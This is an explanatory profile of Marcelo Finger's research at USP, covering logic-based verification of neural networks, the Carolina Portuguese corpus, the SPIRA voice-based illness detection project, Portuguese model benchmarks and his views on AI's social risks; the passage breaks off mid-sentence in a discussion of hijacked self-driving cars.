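# Marcelo Finger on Portuguese-Language AI and the Regulation of AI in Brazil

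## Who is Marcelo Finger, and what did he study before chatbots?

Marcelo Finger is a computer scientist at the Universidade de São Paulo (USP) who works on logic, Portuguese text and speech, and medical uses of artificial intelligence. He explains AI to the public in a column on Rádio USP, the university's station. He also testified to the Senate committee that examined PL 2338/2023, the bill that sets general rules for AI systems in Brazil. Broadcasters and legislators probably turn to him because he works first-hand on Portuguese-language AI, while most AI technology comes from abroad, and because he has spent more than three decades on the narrower question of what a computer can establish by reasoning.

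He earned a degree in electronic engineering at USP in 1988, then a master's (1990) and a doctorate (1994) in computing at Imperial College in London, according to FAPESP, the São Paulo state research foundation. BrCris, a national directory of Brazilian research, lists visiting posts in Toulouse (2011) and at Cornell (2012–2013). He is now a full professor at IME-USP, the university's institute of mathematics and statistics, and a principal investigator at the Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI), which USP runs with FAPESP and IBM. He leads C4AI's Portuguese-language group with Sandra Aluísio and Thiago Pardo.

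A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words, which lets it classify, complete or write text. ChatGPT and its rivals are language models with further training for conversation. A corpus is a large, organised collection of texts or recordings that researchers use to study a language or train a model. In C4AI's *NLP2*, the group describes Carolina, its general corpus of Brazilian Portuguese, as a possible basis for large models that others can adapt. Finger's medical work includes SPIRA, a project that detects respiratory insufficiency from a person's voice.

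### Rules and data

Carolina and SPIRA both rely on learning from data. Finger trained in the older approach, in which people write down facts and rules and the program derives conclusions from them. Such a program might have the rule "anyone with a fever and a stiff neck needs a doctor today" and the facts about one patient, and anyone can follow the steps from there to the advice. But somebody has to write every rule, and the program can't handle cases that no rule covers.

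A neural network, by contrast, consists of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the rule that the network ends up following, and nobody can simply read it off the weights. Preto and Finger (2026), in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, call this the black-box problem and contrast it with logic, where every formula has a defined meaning, though they concede that a large formula can be unreadable too. Finger doesn't present logic as a solution to every problem either, and his paper at the 2025 Brazilian Logic Conference was titled *Inadequacies of logic to address big data*.

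### Adding time to a logic

Ordinary logic treats a statement as true or false regardless of time. But "Ana works in sales" may be true in March and false in June, and a database that keeps old records has to represent both facts. Finger and Gabbay (1992), in *Adding a temporal dimension to a logic system*, distinguish two ways to do this. The internal approach puts the date inside each statement, so that "works in sales" becomes a relation between a person and a time. The external approach leaves the statements unchanged and adds words such as "since" and "until" outside them.

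Finger and his co-author, the logician Dov Gabbay, developed the external method for adding a logic of time T to any logic L. The combined system, which they write T(L), has a timeline, and each moment on it has a complete description of the world in the language of L. The time words connect one moment with another. They can go around a statement of L but never inside it, so L itself does not have to be changed.

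*Adding a temporal dimension to a logic system* shows that several properties of a logic survive when time is added to it, including soundness (the system proves only what is valid), completeness (it proves everything that is valid) and decidability (some procedure always settles, in finite time, whether a formula is valid). This needed proof because combining two sound systems might produce an unsound one. A designer who adds time to a new logic can reuse the general result instead of repeating the proofs. Finger also studied systems with two timelines for databases, one for the history of the world and one for the changing record of it. Such a system can represent a correction made in June to a fact about March.

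### Probabilities that cannot all hold

Much of Finger's later work concerns satisfiability, the question of whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. For example, "Ana or Bruno is in the office", "Ana is out" and "Bruno is out" cannot all be true. This is easy to see with three statements, but the number of combinations of true and false doubles with every new basic fact, and thirty facts give more than a billion. Finger told Toledo (2012), a reporter for FAPESP's news agency, that machine logic had evolved very little in fifty years, while memory and processing power had grown exponentially. The same article classes computing problems as easy, intractable or of unknown difficulty, and satisfiability was then in the last group.

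Probabilistic satisfiability uses probabilities in place of "true". The problem is to decide whether the probabilities assigned to several statements can all hold together. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, traces it to George Boole's 1854 book and notes that later authors rediscovered it several times before Nils Nilsson brought it to AI researchers in 1986.

A small case shows how an assignment can fail. Let A be "it rains tomorrow" and B "the bus is late", with P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.7 and P(A and B) = 0.2. Each number looks harmless. But tomorrow must turn out in exactly one of four ways, and the three assignments fix the probability of three of them:

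| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| B only | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Neither | whatever is left |

The first three rows sum to 1.1, so "Neither" would need a probability of −0.1, which makes the assignment impossible. If P(A) and P(B) stay the same, the overlap must be between 0.3 and 0.6. Boole had this use in mind, working out what the probability of an event can be from the probabilities of connected events.

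Finger also gives a practical reason to care, which he takes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose Alice accepts bets at these odds, each paying 1 real if it wins. Bob sells her a bet on A for 0.60 and a bet on B for 0.70, and buys from her a bet on "A and B" for 0.20. Alice is now down 1.10. If just one of A and B happens, she collects 1 real. If both happen, she collects 2 and owes 1. If neither happens, she collects nothing. She therefore loses at least 10 centavos whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a set of odds rules out this kind of guaranteed loss exactly when the probabilities are jointly satisfiable.

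Finger gives the example of a doctor who supposes that a disease appears only in people who carry at least two of three genes, while population data show each gene in 60% of patients. If the hypothesis is right, patients carry at least two genes on average, but the data put the average at 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The doctor therefore has to give up the hypothesis or doubt the data, even though no single patient refutes the hypothesis.

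Such shortcuts soon stop working. The general problem requires a table with one column for every combination of true and false, and no computer could store that table for a hundred basic facts. A theorem makes a solution feasible by showing that if k probabilities are consistent, at most k + 1 combinations need nonzero probability. The algorithm in the survey, which follows Finger's work with Glauber De Bona, begins with k + 1 columns, some of which may break the fixed rules (in the example, a patient with only one gene). It computes how much probability must be assigned to rule-breaking columns, then runs a satisfiability solver to look for a permitted column that could reduce that amount. It adds that column and repeats. The probabilities are consistent if the amount reaches zero, and inconsistent if the solver runs out of helpful columns first.

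### Proving something about a neural network

The third line of work begins with statements that are partly true. In *Semantics modulo satisfiability with applications*, a doctoral thesis Finger supervised, Preto (2021) adapts the gene puzzle to a bar. The staff say at least two of three friends come to every football match on television, and each friend claims to come to at most 60% of them. In classical terms, these claims can't all be true. But they can be reconciled if all three friends always arrive at half-time and half a match counts as attendance of 0.5.

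The arithmetic behind this comes from Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can take any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not x" has the value 1 − x, and one form of "x or y" has the value x + y, capped at 1. So if "is here" has the value 0.5 for each of two friends, "one or the other is here" has the value 1, which means fully true.

Many neural networks also compute sums with a cut-off. In the networks that Sandro Preto and Finger study, each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with 0, and the output neuron cuts its result off at 0 and 1. A formula's truth value can therefore equal the network's output for every input. Plain Łukasiewicz formulas express only whole-number weights, but trained networks have fractional ones, so Preto and Finger add side conditions. To obtain the value 1/3, for instance, they introduce a variable Z and require that Z equal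 "not (Z or Z)". That means Z = 1 − 2Z, which is true only when Z is 1/3.

Once the network is a set of formulas, a logic solver can be used to answer questions about its behaviour. Preto and Finger describe two such questions in *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, an overview for a Lisbon workshop in July 2026. Reachability is whether any input can push the output up to a given value. Robustness is whether a confident "yes" stays a "yes" when every input shifts by a small amount. A tester could try many inputs and find no failure, but an untried input might still cause one. The solver looks for a counterexample among all the infinitely many possible inputs, and if it establishes that none exists, the property is proved.

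Preto's thesis does this for a network that forecasts rain in Australia. *Proving properties of binary classification neural networks via Łukasiewicz logic* (2023) includes the same case study. The network has four inputs (rainfall, afternoon humidity, morning pressure and whether it rained today) and one hidden layer of four neurons. Its output is the probability of rain tomorrow, and 0.5 or more counts as "yes". Preto trained it on about ten years of daily observations from several cities.

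In the reachability analysis, Preto repeatedly halved the interval and found that the network's maximum output is about 0.537, to within a thousandth. The network therefore never assigns rain a probability above 54%, whatever the weather, which is a weakness in a forecaster. Testing it on a million days might have suggested this limit but could not have ruled out an exception.

Preto showed that when the network gives rain at least 0.52, shifting each input by up to 1/32 of its range cannot change the answer to "no". For answers right at the threshold of 0.50, shifts that small can change the answer, as one would expect of borderline cases. These results do not show whether the forecasts are accurate.

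Translating the network into logic took less than a second, but some robustness checks ran for up to two months on a shared machine. Preto attributes the slow checks to a lack of good techniques for deciding whether one statement follows from another in Łukasiewicz logic.

Translation also becomes a problem as networks grow. The older method divides the space of inputs into regions, and in each region the network behaves as a single linear formula. The number of candidate regions doubles with every hidden neuron, and the rain network had 48 hidden neurons. In *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2025) ran the method on 1,100 random networks. Most candidate regions were empty, but one network with 50 hidden neurons in five wide layers still needed 1,852 regions. Networks with 50 neurons in ten narrow layers never needed more than 228. Preto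 and Finger expected the method to have trouble with networks of realistic size.

In their November 2026 paper, Preto and Finger no longer use regions. They write a small formula for each neuron and add formulas that pass its output to the neurons it connects to. They call the result a logical twin and prove that its size grows only polynomially with the size of the network, which avoids the earlier exponential growth. In their experiments, random networks with 500 hidden neurons took under five seconds on average. The program rounds weights to manageable fractions, so a proof about the twin would strictly apply to a very slightly different network.

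Those experiments measured only how long the translation took. Preto and Finger did not go on to prove any property of the 500-neuron networks, and proving properties was the slow step in the rain study. The method is even further from handling a chatbot, since language models have billions of weights and an architecture it does not yet cover.

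## What has he built for AI in Portuguese?

Finger has contributed mostly data to Portuguese-language AI. Since 2020 he and his colleagues have collected Brazilian texts for Carolina and patients' voices for SPIRA, and trained models on both.

More than 200 million people speak Portuguese, but in *Building Carolina*, Finger, Paixão de Sousa and colleagues (2025) count it as a "low-resource" language, meaning that it has too little text and too few recordings that researchers may legally use. Their main aim is to change that.

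Large Portuguese corpora already existed, but they had drawbacks. brWaC contains 2.68 billion tokens (roughly, words), collected from the web in 24 hours by feeding random pairs of words to a search engine. Categories were published for only its 100 most frequent websites, and it can be used only for research. Another large corpus replaces ten words in every 200 with "@" to reduce copyright problems, which makes it unsuitable for anyone who needs whole sentences.

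C4AI is building several collections in response. C4AI's *Context* lists Carolina, the annotated corpus Portinari, and CORAA, which contains annotated recordings of spoken Portuguese. The team calls Carolina the "mother ship" because Carolina is meant to take in CORAA's transcripts and Portinari's raw texts.

### How the team builds Carolina

Linguists and computer scientists have worked on the corpus together since 2020. *Carolina* (Crespo, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes its first public version. The team named the corpus after Carolina Michaëlis de Vasconcelos, a philologist who in 1911 became the first woman to hold a chair at Lisbon's Faculty of Letters.

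A researcher first surveys each new website by hand, assigning it to a broad type, such as court records or wikis, and noting its licence, folder structure and any information about authors and dates. A program then copies the site, and the team keeps this raw copy in case the original disappears. The standard download program failed on some government sites, so for the Supreme Court the team wrote tools that worked out addresses from file names or clicked through the pages one by one.

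The team then extracts the text and removes duplicates, pages with little text and anything from before 1970. It keeps texts whole or nearly whole because linguists and language models both need the links between sentences.

Finally, each text gets a header with nearly forty possible fields. Here are some of them, with what they would contain for a Supreme Court ruling (the ruling is an invented illustration):

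| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The ruling's page on the court's website | Yes |
| Institution responsible | The Supreme Court | Yes |
| Licence and access conditions | The court's terms for reuse | Yes |
| Download date | The day the team copied the file | Yes |
| Type | Judicial branch | Yes |
| Originality | Share of the text that is not duplicated elsewhere in the corpus | Yes |
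| Author | The judge who wrote it | No |
| Date of the document | The day of the ruling | No |
| Whole or fragment | Whole | No |

The last two are optional, which is a little odd because Carolina is meant to contain whole texts from after 1970. A linguist tracing a word across decades may find texts without a date.

The required fields still allow uses that an undocumented scrape does not. Brazilian law protects a text as soon as someone writes it, and putting it online doesn't waive that protection. With the header, a user can check the terms of each text. If a website withdraws its permission, the team can find everything from that address and leave it out of the next version. Someone who discovers a bias in a model can look for the sources it came from. A student of legal Portuguese can take only the court records, since the download page, C4AI's *corpus-carolina*, has a separate folder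 for each type of text. None of this changes a model that has already been trained on a text. Its makers would have to retrain it, but the numbered versions at least let them establish which texts were used.

The corpus's openness also has limits. C4AI's *Documentation* puts the headers under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, while each text keeps its own terms, which range from public domain to licences that restrict commercial use. A company would therefore have to filter the corpus before using it.

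### What the care costs

Version 1.0 came out in March 2022 with 653 million words, and version 1.1 followed a month later with almost the same text in much smaller files. Version 1.2 (March 2023) grew to 823 million words. The latest release, 1.3 from October 2024, is slightly smaller, with 802 million words in about 2.1 million texts:

| Type of text in version 1.3 | Texts | Words (millions) |
|---|---|---|
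| Wikis | 957,501 | 403.3 |
| Datasets and other corpora | 1,074,032 | 196.5 |
| Judicial branch | 40,398 | 196.2 |
| Legislative branch | 13 | 3.2 |
| Social media | 3,294 | 1.2 |
| University websites | 941 | 1.1 |
| Public-domain works | 26 | 0.6 |
| Journalism | 0 | 0 |

Wikis, court records and existing datasets make up 99% of the words in the corpus. This is a lopsided sample of how Brazilians write, and Finger and colleagues name balance as one of their main challenges. Newspapers are missing because the team needs the copyright owners' permission and decided to wait for the licences rather than relax its rule.

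Building the corpus also takes considerable labour, because every new website needs its own survey. The raw copies contain 124 billion tokens, of which fewer than one in 150 has reached the published corpus. Much of the rest is presumably duplicates, page code and text outside the project's scope, but the ratio gives an idea of how much sorting is involved. The team planned to release version 2.0, called Bea, in 2025, but it does not appear to have come out.

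### PeLLE, a test of the small corpus

In *PeLLE*, Mello, Finger and colleagues (2024) trained three models on Carolina 1.2 to test whether a small, documented corpus can compete with a larger, unsorted one. The models are encoders, which turn text into numbers that a classifier can use but do not write text themselves. In training, a program hides some of the words and the model learns to guess them from the others. The researchers then add a final layer for a particular task and train the model again on labelled examples.

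They trained pPeLLE from scratch on Carolina alone. For xPeLLE and mPeLLE, they started from XLM-R and mBERT, which each cover at least 100 languages, and continued training on Carolina. The main competing models were BERTimbau and Albertina, Portuguese models trained on brWaC, a corpus more than three times as large as Carolina.

One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Two others were to recognise offensive Instagram comments and to sort them into nine classes, most of them kinds of hate speech. The last was to identify the type of a document from Brazil's federal audit court. The scores below are F1, which is lower when there are more missed cases or false alarms and has a maximum of 1. All the models in the table are the smaller "base" size.

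| Model | Sentence pairs | Offensive or not | Nine classes | Audit-court documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pPeLLE | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| xPeLLE | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| mPeLLE | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| BERTimbau | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Albertina | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| mBERT | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

The PeLLE models mostly performed about as well as the others, a respectable result for so little text. They did worse on sentence pairs, where the large version of Albertina reached 0.92. Mello and colleagues suggest that Carolina's court records helped pPeLLE with the audit-court documents. That may be right, but Albertina matched pPeLLE's score without Carolina, and BERTimbau was only 0.02 behind. The models also differ in design and starting point, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of carefully selecting the text. The researchers call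 for tests on more legal data and could not say in general which tasks benefit from curated text and which from size.

They also write that open data places no restrictions on models trained on it. This seems too strong for Carolina, because some of its texts have non-commercial licences.

Newer models have superseded PeLLE. In November 2024 the University of Bonn's *New publication on Portugese NLP* (2024) announced GigaVerbo, a Portuguese collection of 200 billion tokens, and the Tucano models, which generate text. In *NorBERTo*, Silva, Costa and colleagues (2026) trained a newer encoder on 331 billion tokens. Their tokens are often pieces of words, while Carolina's are whole words, but even at three pieces to a word their corpus would be more than a hundred times the size of Carolina. Carolina no longer matters much as a supply of raw text, and its remaining value is the record attached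 to each text.

### SPIRA: detecting illness from a voice

SPIRA began in the first wave of COVID-19, when some patients had dangerously little oxygen in their blood without feeling short of breath. In *SPIRA*, the slides for a 2023 talk, Finger (2023) credits the idea to himself and to Ester Sabino and Anna Sara Levin of USP's medical school. A person would read a sentence into a phone, and a program would flag signs of respiratory insufficiency, in which the lungs do not exchange gases properly. A doctor would then examine the people it flagged.

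Linguists wrote the sentence, which is about how love of one's neighbour helps in facing the coronavirus. It has long but simple words and no obvious place to pause, so a pause may be a sign of trouble. Collectors recorded more than 600 patients in COVID-19 wards and kept 566 recordings, discarding others for faults such as a collector whispering in the background. About 6,000 volunteers supplied the comparison recordings through a web app.

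The patients were recorded in hospital wards and the volunteers were not, so a neural network could score well just by detecting ward noise. The researchers therefore mixed ward noise into the data. They also cut the recordings into four-second pieces so that the networks could not use length to distinguish the two groups. They converted each piece into a grid that shows the strength of the sound at each frequency over time, and trained the networks to tell the patients' grids from the volunteers'.

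The first network was right 87.0% of the time. *Audio MFCC-gram Transformers for respiratory insufficiency detection in COVID-19* (Gauy and Finger, 2022) reported 96.5% with a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, that was first trained on a large amount of ordinary Brazilian speech. *Contrasting Deep Learning Models for Direct Respiratory Insufficiency Detection* (Gauy, Koza and colleagues, July 2024) reported 99.9% with a network that other researchers had pretrained on 5,000 hours of YouTube audio.

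All three figures apply to COVID-19 patients from the pandemic's peak. In *Discriminant audio properties in deep learning based respiratory insufficiency detection*, Gauy, Berti and colleagues (2024) tested networks that did well on those recordings with 26 patients whose insufficiency had various causes, such as asthma and heart disease, and 116 hospital patients without it. The best networks averaged 38.8%, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 82%.

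The researchers suggest that COVID-19 changes the voice distinctively and that the pandemic patients were more severely ill. Unlike the earlier volunteers, the new comparison group also had health problems. When the team trained and tested networks on the new recordings alone, accuracy rose above 95%, so these voices probably carry a usable signal. But with 26 patients, a test set can contain only a handful of them.

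The July 2024 study gives another reason for caution. Its networks also estimated blood oxygen from the voice, using only the 566 ward recordings. Their estimates were off by about 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with one or two for a finger oximeter. The networks could not reliably separate patients above 92%, a common threshold for insufficiency, from those below it. Gauy and colleagues point out that doctors also consider breathing rate, heart rate and other signs, so a network might detect the condition without measuring oxygen. Alternatively, the 99.9% result may depend partly on differences between wards and homes that the added noise did not hide. However, the same network scored above 98% on the newer recordings, where both groups were in similar surroundings. Deciding between these explanations will require data from more patients.

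In 2023, FAPESP approved a successor project coordinated by Finger, according to the project's site, SPIRA-BM (2025). The project ("BM" is for biomarkers) extends the work to severe asthma and the effects of smoking. Getting a larger dataset is hard, and in an interview for SPIRA-BM's *Quem faz o SPIRA* (2025), Finger called obtaining data the project's first and most central challenge. Privacy makes this harder because a voice can identify a patient. The team withheld part of its recordings for that reason, and Finger has also warned senators about voice data.

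SPIRA-BM (2026) plans to build the mobile systems and then test them in clinics. In *SPIRA*, Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2025) describe building the detection system twice and what they learned about collecting data and running the models. In March 2026, SPIRA-BM's *Pesquisadores relatam avanços e desafios em estudo que analisa voz* (2026) called the results promising. It is not yet known whether the tool helps patients in a clinic.

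### Does Portuguese still need its own models?

When the Carolina team started, a Brazilian who wanted a good model of Portuguese had reason to train one. General models from abroad have since become very good at the language. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models followed instructions in Brazilian Portuguese in March 2026. One prompt asks for an analysis of the novel *Dom Casmurro* in 120 to 150 words, with at most five words ending in "-mente" (the Portuguese "-ly"). A program checks each answer, which counts only if it follows every instruction. The test also includes three-turn conversations in which the instructions accumulate.

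| Model | Single prompts | Whole conversations | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.5% | 83% | $5.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.0% | 96% | $1.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.0% | 95% | $0.48 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 87.0% | 87% | $0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.5% | 72% | $0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.5% | 72% | $1.12 |

Sabiazinho-4 comes from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, where most of CAPITU's authors work. GPT-5.2 cost about 39 times as much and did worse in conversations. GPT-5-mini beat Sabiazinho-4 on both measures at ten times its price, and Gemini 3 Flash did so at less than four times its price. Without the extra reasoning, GPT-5.2's score fell to 91.5%.

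GPT-5.2 with high reasoning followed all of CAPITU's instructions about Portuguese word endings, such as the diminutive "-inho", while the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 followed 88.6%. But CAPITU is a weak test of a model's knowledge of Brazil, because many of its hardest items concern counting and its checker accepts any word with the right ending, even if the word is not a true diminutive.

In *Manacá-1B*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe a model they trained from scratch at Brazil's national laboratory for scientific computing, using two graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. Their corpus has 20 billion tokens of openly licensed Brazilian text, mostly from GigaVerbo. The model predicts the last word of a passage correctly 45% of the time, more than any other model under seven billion parameters in the comparison, including one trained on many languages (37%). It gets 27% on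 multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would give 25%. Sabiá-7B, an older and larger Brazilian model adapted from the American company Meta's LLaMA, gets 64% on last words and 47% on the science questions. Manacá-1B is a base model, without the further training that would make it follow instructions.

So the case for local data is much stronger than the case for local models. For example, SPIRA's best network learned about sound in general from YouTube, but it could learn to recognise Brazilian patients only because someone had recorded them. Tests need local material too, even for foreign models. Silva, Gomes and Branco (2026) note in *CLARIN-PT-LDB* that a model asked in Portuguese for "the capital" might plausibly answer Brasília or Lisbon. Their test uses questions like this to check whether a model assumes the culture of Portugal, and they had to write it from scratch because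 translating a test of another culture would not work.

The argument for a Brazilian model has to rest on something other than the highest score. It could rest on price, where Sabiazinho-4 does well, although foreign companies also sell cheap models. It could rest on being able to run the model on one's own machines, but a Brazilian hospital could do that with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Manacá-1B's makers did something rarer by publishing its training log, its code and the sources of its text. This openness is useful in practice. By comparing the converted model with the original, the team found a conversion error that had garbled every capitalised word and cut the model's last-word score from 45% to 25%.

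## What does he say language models can do, and what risks does he see?

Finger published *Inteligência Artificial e os rumos do processamento do português brasileiro* in the USP journal *Estudos Avançados* in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. In it, he traces the computer processing of Portuguese from its beginnings to the boom in applications built on machine learning. He then discusses the field's technical and ethical problems, and ends by insisting that the field cannot be separated from linguistics. He covers more practical risks in a chapter, evidently written before the 2020 US election, for Cozman, Plonski and Neri's *Inteligência Artificial* (2021).

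Finger would keep linguistics because, he writes, language processing deals with what to do and how to do it but doesn't explain the whys of language. Spira, the website of his voice project, quotes this distinction from the essay.

A Brazilian ordering coffee might say "Me dá um café", with the pronoun first, where someone in Lisbon would more likely say "dá-me um café". A model trained on Brazilian text learns to put the pronoun first. The "what" is predicting the next word, and the "how" is adjusting weights until the predictions improve. Neither explains why the two varieties diverged, or how a child in São Paulo learns the pattern from far fewer words than a model needs.

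### Does success show understanding?

If Finger's distinction is a claim about a discipline, it doesn't depend on what models could do in 2021. Even a program that translated Portuguese perfectly wouldn't explain the pronoun. But language models might help a linguist explain it. She could train one model on ordinary Brazilian text and another on the same text with some construction removed, then check whether the second learns the construction anyway. The result would be evidence about what a learner can infer from other sentences. She would still have to think of the experiment and decide whether a model's learning resembles a child's.

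The claim that the models themselves don't understand language is a different and more contested one. Finger's essay cites a well-known argument for it, *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, though the citation doesn't necessarily mean he endorses it. Bender and Koller imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Small talk goes well until the other person meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

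They also tried the bear question on GPT-2, a leading model of 2019, and got useless replies. A current chatbot gives sensible ones. This counts against the story as a forecast of what text-trained systems can write, but it doesn't quite refute the argument, because the web has plenty of advice about bears and the octopus's cable had none. Current models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so they are no longer "trained only on form".

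How much a model's success proves depends on the test. Finger's group learned this when SPIRA's COVID-19 networks failed on patients with other illnesses. Similarly, a language model can do well on a test that resembles its training data and still fail elsewhere. In their introduction to the 2021 book, Cozman and Neri recall that some programs of the 1990s gave the illusion of understanding language but only worked in narrow settings. Today's models differ in how well they handle requests that nobody prepared them for. This is good evidence that they understand language in the practical sense of using it to solve new problems. Higher scores probably won't settle the philosophical dispute over whether anything further is missing.

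### Reasoning, and why a proof checker matters

Finger had tested language models on logic before he wrote the essay. In *A Logical-Based Corpus for Cross-Lingual Evaluation* (2019), which the essay cites, Felipe Salvatore, Finger and Roberto Hirata examined whether neural networks could detect contradictions that depend on words such as "and" and "every", or on counting. In an invented example, "Ana has visited only Chile" contradicts "Ana has visited Japan", and a reader can see this without knowing anything about Ana. High scores on the popular inference tests of the time were hard to interpret because a model could exploit simple patterns in the wording, so the three researchers built new tests around particular logical forms. BERT, the design behind BERTimbau, handled most of the forms better than older networks, but it was weaker on counting. What it learned in English also carried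 over to Portuguese.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Its research system ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider (November 2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The theorem shows that when computers answer yes-or-no questions by reading data, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads than a classical one on most random inputs. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it.

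To use Lean, someone states the theorem in a formal language and writes the proof as a series of small steps. A small core program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. For example, a rule permits the step from "Ana or Bruno is in the office" and "Ana is out" to "Bruno is in the office". Lean rejects the proof if even one step doesn't follow, however long the proof is.

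This matters to a logician because the result no longer depends on trusting whoever found it. A chatbot can write a convincing argument with a gap that a reader may miss. Lean checks the steps in the same way whether they came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a language model. Finger's work on satisfiability also separates finding an answer from checking it. A solver may search for hours for a combination of true and false values that satisfies every statement, but checking that combination takes a moment.

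People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Most questions that people ask chatbots also have no formal version, so Lean can't check, for example, whether a summary of a court case is fair.

In 2012 Finger had seen little progress in machine logic, and he was still fairly gloomy in the 2021 chapter. He writes there that almost everything AI researchers attempt goes wrong, has no known efficient method, or is something no computer can do. The mathematical part of this still holds. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, and finding particular proofs doesn't change that. But such theorems only rule out a method that works in every case, and a system can be extremely useful without one. It is no longer fair to say that almost everything in the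 field goes wrong. Finger had some inkling of this, because he says in the same chapter that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had surprised even researchers with long careers in AI, including him.

### What buyers of AI take home

The chapter grew out of a talk that Finger improvised at the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts. At an earlier event on AI and the courts, speakers from large technology companies had shown that they knew nothing about courts. Finger's first lesson is that intelligence, artificial or otherwise, requires knowledge of the area where people will apply it. The event where he gave the talk was better planned, but a day of optimistic presentations by legal technology firms made him uneasy, so he spoke about what an organisation actually gets when it buys AI.

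Finger says that good data are rare and expensive, and that businesses were wrong to believe that data for almost any purpose were readily available. He gives the example of a program that picks out the main people and companies in a text. Texts are plentiful, but human experts have to mark the main names in them by hand before the program can learn. He adds that a doctor who once worried only about patients would now have to worry about their data too.

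General language models have made part of this out of date. A user can now ask one to list the main companies in a contract without first collecting labelled contracts, but somebody still needs correct answers to check the list against. The 2020 paper on GPT-3, which Finger's essay cites, reported that a model could perform some tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions.

Expert judgement has also returned at another stage of training. Finger discussed this on 28 August 2026 in *De Olho na IA* ("Keeping an Eye on AI"), his Rádio USP column. *A personalidade das LLMs* ("The Personality of Large Language Models"; Avanza, 2026) summarises the broadcast in one line as the evolution of AI from machine learning to human training. His opinion of this change can't be inferred from the summary.

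A model trained only to predict words may continue a question with more questions, because some web pages do. Its makers then train it on examples of good answers that people have written. After that, people or other models compare pairs of its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. These choices largely determine the model's tone and how readily it expresses uncertainty or flatters. "Personality" is a reasonable word for the result if it means a stable pattern of behaviour, which needn't imply that the model has a self.

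The chapter predates everyday use of chatbots and doesn't cover the answers they make up. His lesson about courts still applies to those answers, because a reader has to know the case law to notice that a fluent brief cites a ruling that doesn't exist.

### Jobs, schooling and wealth

Finger is wary of both panic and complacency about jobs. He cites a 2019 report from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which estimated that a quarter of US jobs were highly exposed to automation in the coming decades. But he points out that automation has threatened jobs since the Second World War without making them disappear. Transistors pushed some designers of valve circuits into early retirement, and internet searches replaced much of the case-law research in legal offices. New occupations appeared, and the middle class grew in many countries. Schooling also expanded greatly, and he treats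 that as a condition of the good outcome.

He expects the retraining for AI to go deeper, because finishing secondary school will no longer be enough. Developers, teachers, students and ordinary users would all need it, and universities would train the first trainers. Some of the new specialists might be what he calls centaurs, people who have learned to work with AI as if they were half human and half machine. He also doubts that people who grow up with AI will necessarily use it best, because those who learned their work without it know there are other ways to do it.

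Finger acknowledges that a ride-hailing driver who loses work to automation can't count on becoming a developer of the software that replaced him. Collecting and cleaning data would create jobs, he says, but a newcomer with little knowledge would probably get a low-paid auxiliary one.

Language models have since become able to write software, so developers' jobs are exposed too. That weakens the assumption that university-level technical training leads to a secure job. It also weakens the argument from history, because earlier machines replaced particular skills, while a language model can be used in many occupations at once. New kinds of work may again make up for the losses, but seventy years of earlier automation don't prove that they will. Finger thought the largest economic danger might instead be the concentration of wealth, and he suggested education as the likely remedy here too.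 This seems incomplete, because a better-educated workforce doesn't by itself change who owns the models and the computers they run on.

### Fear, fakes and bias

Finger thought that fear might cause another AI "winter". The field has been through at least two such periods, when money and interest dried up because researchers had promised more than they could deliver.

With self-driving cars, he worries more about criminals taking control of them than about accidents. Deaths of passengers or pedestrians would hardly be the main obstacle, he argues, since ordinary cars kill far more people and nobody proposes to ban them. But criminals could seize 200 cars and drive them at a police station or at Congress. They could also take over one car, stop it at the edge of a cliff and give the passenger 60 seconds to pay. A few cases like these could leave people feeling so defenceless that they refuse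 to use the service.

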